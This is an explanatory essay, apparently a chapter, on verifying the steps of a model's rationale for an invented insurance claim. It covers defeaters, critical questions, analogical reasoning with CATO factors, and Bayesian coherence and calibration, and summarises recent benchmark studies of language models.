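An engine's result, like a solver's proof, depends on an accurate translation. Suppose a translator enters the plumber's late visit as evidence that the leak was not sudden. This turns an undercutting attack into a rebuttal. If the insurer ranks plumbers' reports above the new evidence, the rebuttal fails and S3 stands. If the translator had entered the visit as an undercutting attack, it would have defeated S3 regardless of the ranking.

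In one of ArgGYM's tasks, models translate English into formal rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 99.2% of these problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 67.5% and GPT-OSS 120B on 14.2%. But the English comes from sentence templates that express the distinctions between strict and defeasible rules, premises and preferences, which the word "so" in S3 makes much less clear.

The engine also cannot check whether the list of objections is complete. If nobody enters the photograph or the date of the repair, the engine reports that the leak was sudden, because A has no defeater. In a case with hundreds of pages of evidence, finding the relevant facts may be most of the work.

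### Questions that help to find defeaters

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, which they called *argument schemes*. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* about the ways arguments of that type tend to fail. S3 fits the scheme for expert opinion, in which an expert in some field makes a claim within that field, so the claim is plausibly true. Walton's six questions for this scheme appear below in simplified form, each applied to S3.

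| Question | Applied to S3 | What a bad answer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source a credible expert? | Is he a qualified plumber? | The link |
| Is the claim within the expert's field? | Can he judge how long a pipe leaked, or only how to mend it? | The link |
| What did the expert actually say? | Did he write "burst suddenly", or is that the model's paraphrase? | The premise |
| Is the expert trustworthy? | Will he earn money from the repairs if the insurer pays? | The link |
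| Do other experts agree? | Did a loss adjuster find signs of seepage? | The conclusion |
| Does the claim rest on evidence? | Did he see the break before the repair? | The link |

The last question leads directly to the late visit. None of the six clearly leads to the photograph, because the stain it shows is not another expert's opinion. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, use a version that fills this gap. In their example, a Dr Smith says that nobody needs sunscreen in May, and they ask both whether other experts agree and whether the claim fits the known evidence about the sun in May. The equivalent question for S3 is whether a sudden burst fits the condition of the pipe and the wall, which would bring in both the photograph and the damp reading.

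An unanswered question does not defeat a step by itself. If the file does not say whether the plumber earns money from repairs, that is no evidence that he does. A checker that failed S3 until it had good answers to all six questions would reject nearly all testimony. But some gaps matter more than others. If nobody knows whether the plumber saw the break, his report deserves much less trust, because seeing it would make him a good source. The checker could pass S3 provisionally and ask for the dates of the visit and the repair before the insurer relies on it.

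Other schemes have different questions, such as how similar the cases are in an argument from analogy. Choosing the wrong scheme therefore leads to the wrong questions, which is another reason to identify the kind of step before testing it.

### How well models choose the questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions, with nearly 5,000 questions about them. Annotators marked a question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. The other questions were either unlikely to challenge anything or invalid, for example because they were too general or criticised an argument the speaker had not made.

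They then asked 11 models to write three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with just under 57% of its questions rated useful on average across three automatic scoring methods. These scores are probably slightly too low, because the methods counted a question as not useful if it didn't match any that people had already labelled. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

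Some models relied on stock questions. About half of the questions from the two Qwen2.5-VL models asked either how the speaker addressed a related matter or what evidence the speaker gave. Asking what evidence supports the plumber's claim is reasonable, but less likely to reveal the late visit than asking when he saw the pipe.

Models also judged the questions poorly. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, agreement with human labels was never above 0.1, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when it only had to match each new question to one that people had already labelled, but a checker working on a new insurance claim has no labelled questions to match against.

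*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition based on these passages. One small model wrote eight questions, four with the relevant schemes in its prompt and four without, and another chose the best three. The system scored 67.6% after people checked the questions that the automatic scoring could not match.

In an earlier test of the system, 56.5% of the chosen questions were useful with schemes in the prompt, compared with 57.7% without them. Choosing from both sets of questions raised the share to 62.4%. Walton's lists therefore seem more useful as an addition to a model's own questions than as a replacement for them.

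The questions the model chose were useful 59.3% of the time, only slightly more often than random choices from the same eight, at 55.9%. Someone who knew the labels could have reached 93.5%, so most sets of eight contained enough good questions, but the model often failed to choose them. A checker could avoid this problem by asking all eight questions about the step, though it would spend time on some poor ones.

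These tests measure how many of a model's questions are useful, not how many of the real defeaters those questions would find. Three useful questions about the plumber's training would score perfectly but miss an important objection about the date of the repair.

### Scoring a model's answers to critical questions

Critical questions can also test whether a model is able to defend its own argument. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, did this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly correct answer. Their method has four phases:

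1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers collect the reasoning that came before it and the justification that accompanied it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The tested model answers the questions, once to defend its reasoning and once to defend its justification.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score each defence separately.

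The scores use three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier. The premises must be acceptable and relevant to the conclusion, and together they must give adequate grounds for it. The judges decided whether each answer met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, then scored the defence as a whole in a similar way. A defence counted as a failure if any of these scores was "not at all".

The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the disagreements. That is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because only 18.2% of the scored defences failed, and two judges who each randomly marked that share as failed would agree about 70% of the time.

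| Model | Defences that failed (%) | Same scheme in reasoning and justification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | Not available |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3 | 78.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3 | 77.0 |
| Mistral Large | 12.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 | 62.5 |

Almost all the failures concerned adequate grounds. The models' premises were usually acceptable and nearly always relevant, but they often did not support the verdict well enough. Some of Llama's failures may have come from the set-up, because Llama often ignored the required answer format and the system then treated the whole response as reasoning.

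The last column covers eight models and leaves out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning. On at least 20% of the dilemmas, each of the eight used a different scheme in its justification than in its reasoning. The most common scheme, which weighs actions against values, fell from about 72% of the reasoning texts to 67% of the justifications. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%.

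Both arguments can be correct even if their schemes differ, since an action can both respect a value and have good consequences. But the change of scheme is a reason to ask whether the justification is faithful. Some of the changes may come from inconsistent classification, because one model classified all the texts. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was only a summary from the provider, which may differ from the original reasoning.

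For all eight models, defences of the reasoning scored slightly higher than defences of the justification. This may be partly because the models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only one when defending their justification.

### Could a fluent defence pass as a good one?

Language models wrote these defences and other language models scored them, so a judge might reward a confident, well-organised answer even when its argument is weak. Henselmans and colleagues note that leading models can now out-persuade expert human debaters.

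Some of their results count against the simplest form of this worry. Defences with high scores for grounds were barely longer than those with low scores, with median lengths of 767 and 738 words. The judges also did not seem to favour their own family of models, since GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for insufficient grounds about as often as Claude did. But the two judges could agree because both reward the same style.

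The results on hedging are more troubling, because defences with low scores for grounds used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" about 50% more often than the rest. Evasive answers deserve low scores, but honest answers use these words too, and Henselmans and colleagues say their scoring cannot distinguish justified caution from evasion. Because the dilemmas have no answer key, the study also cannot show how often the judges passed a bad defence.

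The method can still expose a model that contradicts itself or relies on a false premise, if the judge notices. But a high score does not prove that a step is correct, so a checker should verify the facts in each answer separately.

Suppose the checker asks whether the plumber saw the break. One model answers that an experienced plumber would have examined the pipe carefully before writing his report. Another answers that the file doesn't contain this information. The first answer gives no evidence about this visit, though it sounds stronger and might score higher for grounds. The checker should look for the dates of the repair and the visit. If the repair was on 4 March and the visit on 6 March, it should add the late visit to the arguments as an undercutting attack. The engine will then reject S3, however persuasive the model's defense of it was.

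## Checking steps that argue by analogy

S6 depends on the policy covering the burst pipe, and in the rationale only S5 supports that. In S5, the model concludes that a burst pipe counts as a fixture too, because the insurer once paid for a burst washing-machine hose. To check this step, we have to decide whether the hose and the pipe are alike in the way that matters.

### The parts of an analogical argument

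The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such an argument, with S as the source case and T as the target case:

1. S is similar to T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. So T also has Q, or something like it.

In S5, the source is the hose claim, the target is the pipe claim, and Q is the property of counting as a fixture. Bad analogies fit this form just as well as good ones do, because the form doesn't include a reason why the known similarities should make Q more likely.

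The philosopher Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, set the two cases side by side in a table. For S5, with some invented details added, the table might be:

| Hose claim (source) | Pipe claim (target) |
|---|---|
| Burst | Burst |
| Connected to the water supply | Connected to the water supply |
| Grey | Copper-coloured |
| Part of an appliance | Part of the building |
| Counted as a fixture | Counts as a fixture? |

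Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns *horizontal* relations, and the connections between a case's features within a column *vertical* relations. For example, the hose and the pipe both being connected to the water supply is a horizontal relation, while the hose counting as a fixture because it was connected is a vertical one. S5 needs both kinds, but the only relation it includes is that both items burst.

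### Why counting similarities is not a test

Dedre Gentner (1983) explains in *Structure-Mapping* why scoring an analogy by counting shared features and subtracting differences fails. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as good if their shapes differed. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

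Court cases also show that counting similarities can give the wrong answer. In 1932, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care because the harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to examine the contents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a court later extended this principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle of ginger beer does, so counting similarities would probably have extended the principle to the crane.

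Gentner instead ignores most attributes of single objects, such as colour, and compares the relations between objects. She also gives priority to relations that belong to a connected system. When we compare an atom to the solar system, we carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, but not that it is hotter, because its mass, unlike its heat, helps explain why they orbit it.

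This describes how people interpret analogies, but it is not a reliable test of whether the conclusion is true. For example, someone might argue that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is also frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars even though the match is less complete.

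Hesse concentrated on the vertical relations. She required observable similarities between the cases, a causal connection between the shared features and the transferred one, and no known difference in anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia entry describes these conditions as too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods.

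Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, requires that we can say clearly how the shared features are connected to Q in the source case, and that we have reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. The connection can be a cause, a proof or something else. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so we might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To assess this guess, we should check whether the proof for rectangles relies on anything known to fail in three dimensions.

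### Four checks on S5

In an insurance claim, the connection is usually the reason for the earlier decision. We can therefore ask four questions about S5.

**Are the shared features real?** The record of the earlier payment should show whether the hose burst and how it was connected. The claim that the pipe burst comes from S3, so this similarity is only as reliable as the plumber's report.

**Do the similarities bear on the conclusion?** Bursting doesn't bear on it, because how an item fails doesn't affect whether it is a fixture. S5 mentions no other similarity, so as written it gives no good reason for its conclusion. A permanent connection to the water supply is a more promising similarity, since a fixture is roughly something fixed in place. A checker can add this to the step, but should record that the model didn't supply it.

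**Is there a relevant difference?** The hose was grey and the pipe is copper-coloured, but the insurer would have paid for a white hose too, so the difference in colour is irrelevant. Suppose, though, that the policy lists appliances under a separate heading, which S1 left out, and covers their hoses there. The insurer could then have paid for the hose without treating it as a fixture, so the payment would not be evidence that things connected to the water supply are fixtures. The appliance heading wouldn't cover the pipe, because the pipe isn't part of an appliance.

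The separate listing therefore defeats S5 by undercutting it, unless the record shows that the insurer paid under the heading for fixtures anyway. The listing is not evidence against the pipe being a fixture, and a pipe in a wall may be a better example of a fixture than a hose is.

**Does an equally close case support the opposite conclusion?** Suppose the insurer once refused to pay for a burst pipe under a floor because it regarded hidden pipework as part of the structure. That case is at least as close as the hose case, so S5 isn't justified until someone gives a reason to prefer one precedent to the other. If the insurer had refused because the customer claimed too late, the case wouldn't count against S5, because the timing of a claim has nothing to do with fixtures.

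Even if S5 passes all four checks, its wording may be too strong. One earlier payment might make it plausible that the pipe is a fixture, but S5 is worded as if this were certain. Adding the rule that everything connected to the water supply is a fixture would make the step a deduction, but one payment is weak evidence for such a general rule.

### What happens when a model weighs the precedents

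A simpler method would be to show a model the policy and the past cases and let it decide which cases matter. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how past cases affect a model's approval decisions. They paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties, travel insurance and similar matters, and chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then showed the model each request with three past cases, which were close copies of the request with a few details changed.

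Changing only the recorded decisions in the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

One customer requested a refund on a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, an hour over the limit for an automatic refund. An update had removed a feature that the seller had advertised. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when the three past decisions were denials, and in all six when they were approvals. In one of its six approvals, it gave "similar past cases" as part of its reason. But two of the three supposed past approvals broke the written policy. One was for an in-game purchase that the policy excludes, and the other was for a player who had lost the right to a refund after being banned for cheating.

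The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues showed the past cases without decisions, DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often if the facts supported approval than if they supported denial. This may be because a request looks weaker next to three strong ones.

Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests. The drop was 24.6 points for requests that people would approve and 23.3 points for those they would deny. A sensible correction would have mainly affected requests that deserved denial, so the model was not simply correcting its mistakes.

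Past decisions should have some influence, since the point of keeping precedents is to treat like cases alike. But they also affected requests that were not close calls. Without past cases, GPT-5.6 Luna decided 45 of the requests the same way in all six attempts, yet changing the recorded decisions raised its approval rate on these by 27.2 points. A model that follows the recorded outcome of the hose claim could miss the appliance heading, just as DeepSeek missed the rules about bans and in-game purchases.

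### Factors and significant distinctions

Lawyers often have to argue that a precedent differs from the current case in a way that matters. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested whether models can find such differences. They used CATO, an older computer model of arguments about trade secrets, which describes each case by its *factors*, typical patterns of facts that each favour one side. For example, "the plaintiff took no security measures" favours the defendant.

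A *distinction* is a difference in factors that weakens the argument for following the precedent. Let F₁ be the set of factors in the current case and F₂ the set in the precedent. A factor f is a distinction if either of these holds:

- f is in F₂ but not in F₁, and favours the side that won the precedent.
- f is in F₁ but not in F₂, and favours the side that lost the precedent.

Zhang and colleagues use a hierarchy to decide which distinctions matter. Factors support broader *concerns*, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and concerns support the main legal *issues*, such as whether the information was a trade secret. Each link is strong or weak, and a path with any weak link is weak. Support is *effective* unless it comes through a weak path and a factor for the other side has a strong path to the same concern.

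Only one of the two cases has the distinguishing factor. A lawyer can *emphasize* the distinction if, on at least one concern or issue that the factor supports, the case without the factor has no effective support for the side the factor favours. The opponent can *downplay* the distinction if, on at least one such concern or issue, that case has other effective support for the same side. The distinction is *significant* if the lawyer can emphasize it and the opponent cannot downplay it.

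Exactly one of these moves is available if a factor supports only one concern, but both may be available if it supports several. A distinction is therefore significant only when the other case has no substitute for the distinguishing factor on any concern or issue that factor supports.

In the study's worked example, Company A is suing a former employee. The employee knew that the information was confidential, which favours the company. But the company had no security measures and had waived confidentiality, and both facts favour the employee. In the precedent, Company B had no security measures and lost. The comparison goes as follows:

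- The lack of security measures is in both cases, so it is not a distinction.
- The waiver is only in the current case, but favours the side that won the precedent. It makes the precedent's result more fitting, so it is not a distinction either.
- The employee's knowledge is only in the current case and favours the side that lost the precedent, so it is a distinction.

The employee's knowledge supports the claim that he had notice of confidentiality, which in turn supports the claim that there was a confidential relationship. Nothing in Company B's case supports either claim for the company. Company A can therefore emphasize this distinction and the employee can't downplay it, so the distinction is significant.

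Now suppose that Company B's employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement, which in the hierarchy supports a confidential relationship but not notice. Company A could still emphasize the missing notice. But its opponent could reply that Company B also had a confidential relationship and lost anyway, so the distinction would no longer be significant.

We can treat S5 the same way. The customer won the hose case, where the separate cover for appliances was a factor in their favour. The pipe claim lacks that factor, so the factor is a distinction between the two cases. The distinction is significant unless something else in the pipe claim supports cover, such as a definition of fixtures that names pipes. The colour of the hose doesn't count, because it favours neither side.

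### How models did with the hierarchy in front of them

Zhang and colleagues generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in every case. Models had to list all the distinctions in the first task, decide whether a given distinction could be emphasized or downplayed in the second, and list all the significant distinctions in the third. An answer to the first or third task counted only if the whole list was right. The last column gives the average length of the models' reasoning in tokens, the pieces of text models generate.

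| Model | Find distinctions (%) | Analyse one distinction (%) | Find all significant distinctions (%) | Tokens on the third task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 | 7,025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 | 7,019 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 | 15,678 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 | 3,943 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 | 15,262 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 | Not applicable |

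Scores fall on the third task partly because a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If Qwen3's thinking version judged each of four distinctions independently with 78.7% accuracy, it would get all four right about 38% of the time, which is close to its actual score. But the same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, far above its actual 23.3%. GPT-5 could usually analyse a distinction when someone pointed it out, but it rarely completed a whole comparison without a mistake. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

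In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly classified as a significant difference from the precedent that the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. It did not account for the invasive techniques the defendant in the precedent had used to get the information, which supported the same legal issue. A checker can make this mistake with any analogy if it finds a difference and does not look for a substitute, which is another fact that supports the same issue.

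Reasoning before answering clearly helped, as the two versions of Qwen3 show. But on the second task, most models wrote more when they were wrong, although Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less. GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops. Harder problems could also explain the pattern, since they would lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

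Zhang and colleagues could give exact scores only because they supplied the factors and the hierarchy, from which a program can calculate the right answer. In an ordinary rationale, someone first has to find the factors in the text and decide what each one supports.

Finding factors may be the easier part. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, a study mainly of models' internal workings, Zhang and Ashley (2026) used models to write and label short passages illustrating CATO's 26 factors. When people checked 220 passages without seeing the labels, they agreed with the models on 217. However, the study kept only passages on which the models' labels had confirmed the intended factor, and even a simple program based on words and word pairs could identify the factors almost perfectly. A real claim file mixes relevant facts with many others and seldom states them so plainly.

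The hierarchy is harder to replace because it contains the judgements about relevance. Legal experts worked out CATO's factors from decided trade-secret cases. If a model drew up a hierarchy for household insurance and left out the appliance heading, a solver could apply the hierarchy correctly and still reach the wrong verdict on S5.

### Who judges relevance without a hierarchy

Without a hierarchy, a person or a model has to judge relevance directly, and people often disagree. In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) asked seven graduate students to rate 45 teaching analogies, such as comparing the atom to the solar system. Each of the 15 concepts had three analogies. The students rated each analogy from 1 to 3 for coherence, explanatory power and the soundness of its *mapping*, which is how well the parts of the two systems correspond. They also ranked the three analogies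 for each concept by how useful they were for learning.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same analogies. The table shows how much the students agreed with each other (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and the average correlation between Claude's ratings and each student's, calculated from the seven correlations that Barakat and Kochmar report.

| Judgement | Agreement among students | Average correlation with Claude |
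|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Mapping soundness | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Explanatory power | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Ranking | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Of these, mapping soundness is closest to what a checker needs, and it had the lowest agreement in both columns. The students agreed most on rankings, probably because two people can agree that one comparison is the best of three and still disagree about whether to score it 2 or 3.

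Barakat and Kochmar conclude that Claude is more reliable at comparing analogies than at scoring them. The evidence is mixed, because Claude's scores for explanatory power correlated with the students' about as well as its rankings did. The correlations for ranking also ranged from 0.13 with one student to 0.71 with another.

Claude rated a larger set of model-written analogies, which averaged 2.46 for coherence but only 1.84 for mapping. By these ratings, analogies often made intuitive sense even when their parts didn't correspond well. S5 is like this too, since a hose and a pipe are an obvious pair.

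These ratings measure whether an analogy helps people learn, not whether its conclusion is true. The solar system can help a student picture an atom, but the student would be wrong to infer that the nucleus is hot. Comparing precedents may still be useful for S5. A judge could decide whether the hose case or the refused case of the pipe under the floor is closer to the present claim, although even the closer one might not be close enough.

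### Analogies in free text

Little work seems to test whether a program can find bad analogies in a model's free-text rationale. Existing methods cover parts of this task. The list of critical questions that Favero and colleagues gave their model includes two about analogies: whether the cases are similar enough in relevant respects, and whether any differences undermine the comparison. These are good questions, but the list gives no method for answering them. *R-Debater* (2025), a system for writing debate speeches, has a similar gap. Its scoring guide requires the judge to check whether a cited case is "truly pertinent", but leaves the judge to decide what is pertinent.

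*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) includes prompts for extracting an analogy from a written solution, with instructions to list which things correspond and to match them by function instead of surface similarity. Listing the matches this way would help with the first two checks, because it would show that S5 pairs the hose with the pipe without giving a function relevant to being a fixture.

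*Feature Resemblance* (2026) divides an analogy into a premise that the source and target are similar, a premise that the source has some property, and a conclusion that the target has it too. But it measures only whether a model carries the property over, and notes that the conclusion may be false. By that measure, a model that called the pipe a fixture by analogy with the hose would succeed whether or not the pipe was a fixture under the policy.

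The other two checks require a program to search beyond the rationale. Neither the appliance heading nor the refused claim appears in S5, so even a perfect extraction of its analogy would miss both. The program needs the full policy and the insurer's past decisions, including the reasons for them.

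## Checking probabilistic steps

The conclusion of S4 is that the leak is about 86% likely to have been sudden. A checker can be certain that this figure is right without knowing how the pipe failed, because the probability of a claim is different from the reliability of the step that produced it. The two are often confused, both in rationales and in verification.

### Three numbers that look alike

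| Number | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of support | How probable the conclusion is, given the premises | "The leak is 86% likely to have been sudden." |
| Checker's confidence | How sure the verifier is that the step is correct | "I am 99% sure that S4 is correct." |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is | "I am 95% confident in this assessment." |

If its statistics are sound and the division is right, S4 is correct even if the leak turns out to have been gradual.

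Suppose a model judge gives S2 an 86% chance of being a valid deduction. That figure is the judge's confidence in the step, not the probability that the customer claimed in time, and counting the days again will move it to 100% or zero. Only new evidence about the leak can change the 86% in S4, so repeating the division won't affect it.

A verifier that mixes up the first two numbers will reward overstatement. If it passes only steps that score above 90% and treats the 86% in S4 as a score, it will reject S4 but might pass a version with "99% likely" instead.

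The model's stated confidence is the hardest to use, because it is often unclear what it refers to. "I am 95% confident in this assessment" could refer to the leak, the calculation or the advice to pay. If it refers to the leak, it contradicts S4.

### Arithmetic and coherence

A checker can put five questions to a probabilistic step, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does the arithmetic give the stated figure?
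2. Do the stated probabilities fit together?
3. Does the base rate come from cases like this one?
4. Does the step count each piece of evidence only once?
5. Do claims with this probability come true about that often?

For the first question, let S mean that the leak was sudden and R that the damp reading occurred. P(S | R) is the probability of S given R, and Bayes' rule gives it as

P(S | R) = P(R | S) × P(S) / [P(R | S) × P(S) + P(R | ¬S) × P(¬S)]

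= (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857.

A common mistake is to answer 80%, which is the probability of the reading given a sudden leak, not the other way round.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the reading, the odds of a sudden leak are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The reading is four times as common in sudden leaks as in gradual ones, and this factor is its *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying 1.5 by 4 gives odds of 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

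The second question is about *coherence*, which means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. Three of these rules cover most of what a rationale is likely to get wrong:

- Complements: P(A) + P(¬A) = 1.
- Conjunctions: P(A and B) is never more than P(A).
- Conditional probabilities: P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B).

If the leak is 86% likely to have been sudden, it is 14% likely not to have been. The chance that it was both sudden and covered is at most 86%. If a sudden leak from this pipe has a 70% chance of being covered, the chance of both is about 60%.

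The traditional argument for coherence uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone should accept given their stated probabilities but that is sure to lose them money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns probabilities of 60% and 50% to two mutually exclusive outcomes. That person should be willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if the first outcome occurs, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if the second occurs. They would spend 1.10 and get back at most 1.

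Models often fail such tests. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two models on 160 items, each with three possible labels, such as one sentence implying another, contradicting it or doing neither. For each label, they asked separately for the probability that it applied and the probability that it did not. The models were Jev, a commercial model that answers with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B without its thinking mode. The researchers took Qwen's probabilities both from the figure it wrote and from the likelihood it gave to "yes" as its first word.

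| System | Average distance of the two probabilities from a total of 1 | Pairs with both answers above or both below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen, written figure | 0.122 | 11.9% |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 41.7% |

By the first-word measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev did better, but its errors were about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

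A checker's results also depend on whether it asks its questions in one conversation or several. When Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events in separate chats, the answers broke the rules more than half the time for almost every model and rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. A model with its earlier answers in context can make later ones match. The figures in a rationale may therefore agree with each other even if the model would give different ones in a new chat.

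Coherence is necessary for a set of figures to be correct, but it isn't sufficient, because many different sets are coherent. If the model had invented a base rate of 20%, Bayes' rule would have given 0.16 / 0.32, or 50%, and the probabilities in the step would still have been coherent. A checker would have needed the insurer's records to find that the base rate was wrong.

### Base rates and double counting

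Even a base rate from the records may describe the wrong cases. The 60% in S4 is the share of past leaks that were sudden, but it is unclear which leaks were counted. If the figure comes from claims, it probably overstates the share of sudden leaks, because customers have little reason to claim for seepage that the policy excludes. Suppose only 30% of leaks from old copper pipes were sudden. With the same likelihood ratio, the answer would be 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. The checker should look for the narrowest group that includes this pipe and still has enough cases to give a reliable figure. It should also check that the 80% and 20% hold for that group.

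The fourth question matters when someone combines S4 with S3. Suppose again that plumbers report a sudden burst in 90% of sudden leaks and 30% of gradual ones, so such a report has a likelihood ratio of three. The odds were 6 to 1 after the damp reading, and the report raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

That is correct if the 60% covers all past leaks. But if it covers only leaks that a plumber had called sudden, it already reflects the plumber's report. The answer is then 86%, and multiplying by three to get 95% counts the report twice.

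The difference matters even more when something discredits the plumber's report. If he arrived after the repair and his report is not evidence, we have to remove it from the base rate. Dividing the odds of 6 to 1 by three gives 2 to 1, or 67%. With the damp reading but without the plumber's report, the probability of a sudden leak would be 86% only if the 60% base rate had not depended on plumbers' reports.

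Two pieces of evidence can also overlap without either being part of the base rate. Multiplying their likelihood ratios assumes that they are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the leak was sudden, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the plumber based his report only on the damp reading, the report adds no evidence and the answer is still 86%. A checker can't detect this from the numbers, so it has to find out how the plumber reached his view.

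### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the leaks it calls 86% likely to have been sudden, about 86% should prove to be sudden. The insurer can't check this from one leak, since either outcome is compatible with 86%. It would need many past cases with known causes, and from them it would learn how far to trust such figures in general.

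Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. If 60% of leaks are sudden and the rest are gradual, a model could answer "60%" whenever someone asks if a leak was sudden, but correctly answer 100% or 0% whenever someone asks if it was gradual. The model would be perfectly calibrated on both questions, yet its two probabilities would add up to 1.6 for every gradual leak and 0.6 for every sudden one, instead of 1. As Li and colleagues point out, calibration is an average over many cases, whereas someone deciding a claim needs the probabilities for that claim to agree.

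### Building an estimate to compare with the step

S4 is unusually easy to check because the file contains the statistics. More often a model simply writes "the leak was probably sudden", and the checker needs an estimate of its own. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, describe a way to build one from many small judgements by a language model. Applied to the leak, their system, BIRD, would work as follows:

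1. The model sees only the general question, whether a pipe leak was sudden or gradual. It writes sentences about situations that would make each answer more likely, and condenses them into factors with a few possible values, such as "stain under the pipe: old, fresh or none".
2. It labels each value as favouring sudden, favouring gradual or neutral. BIRD drops any factor whose values are all neutral.
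3. BIRD makes up 128 complete cases by choosing a value for every factor. The model rates each case on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which BIRD converts into percentages.
4. A program gives each value a probability, adjusting these until a formula that combines them comes as close as possible to the model's ratings.
5. The model reads the actual file and decides which values it implies. For factors that the file doesn't mention, BIRD treats every value as equally likely.
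6. The formula gives a probability for each answer, and BIRD chooses the higher.

If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of a sudden leak given each factor's value alone, the formula is

P(sudden) = (p₁ × … × pₙ) / [p₁ × … × pₙ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ)].

This amounts to multiplying odds, so each factor has the same effect whatever the others are, which is the *naive* independence assumption. BIRD starts from even odds. From there, the damp reading alone would make a sudden leak 80% likely, and the plumber's report alone 75%. Together they give 0.6 / 0.65, or 92%. The earlier answer was 95% because it also used the base rate of 60%.

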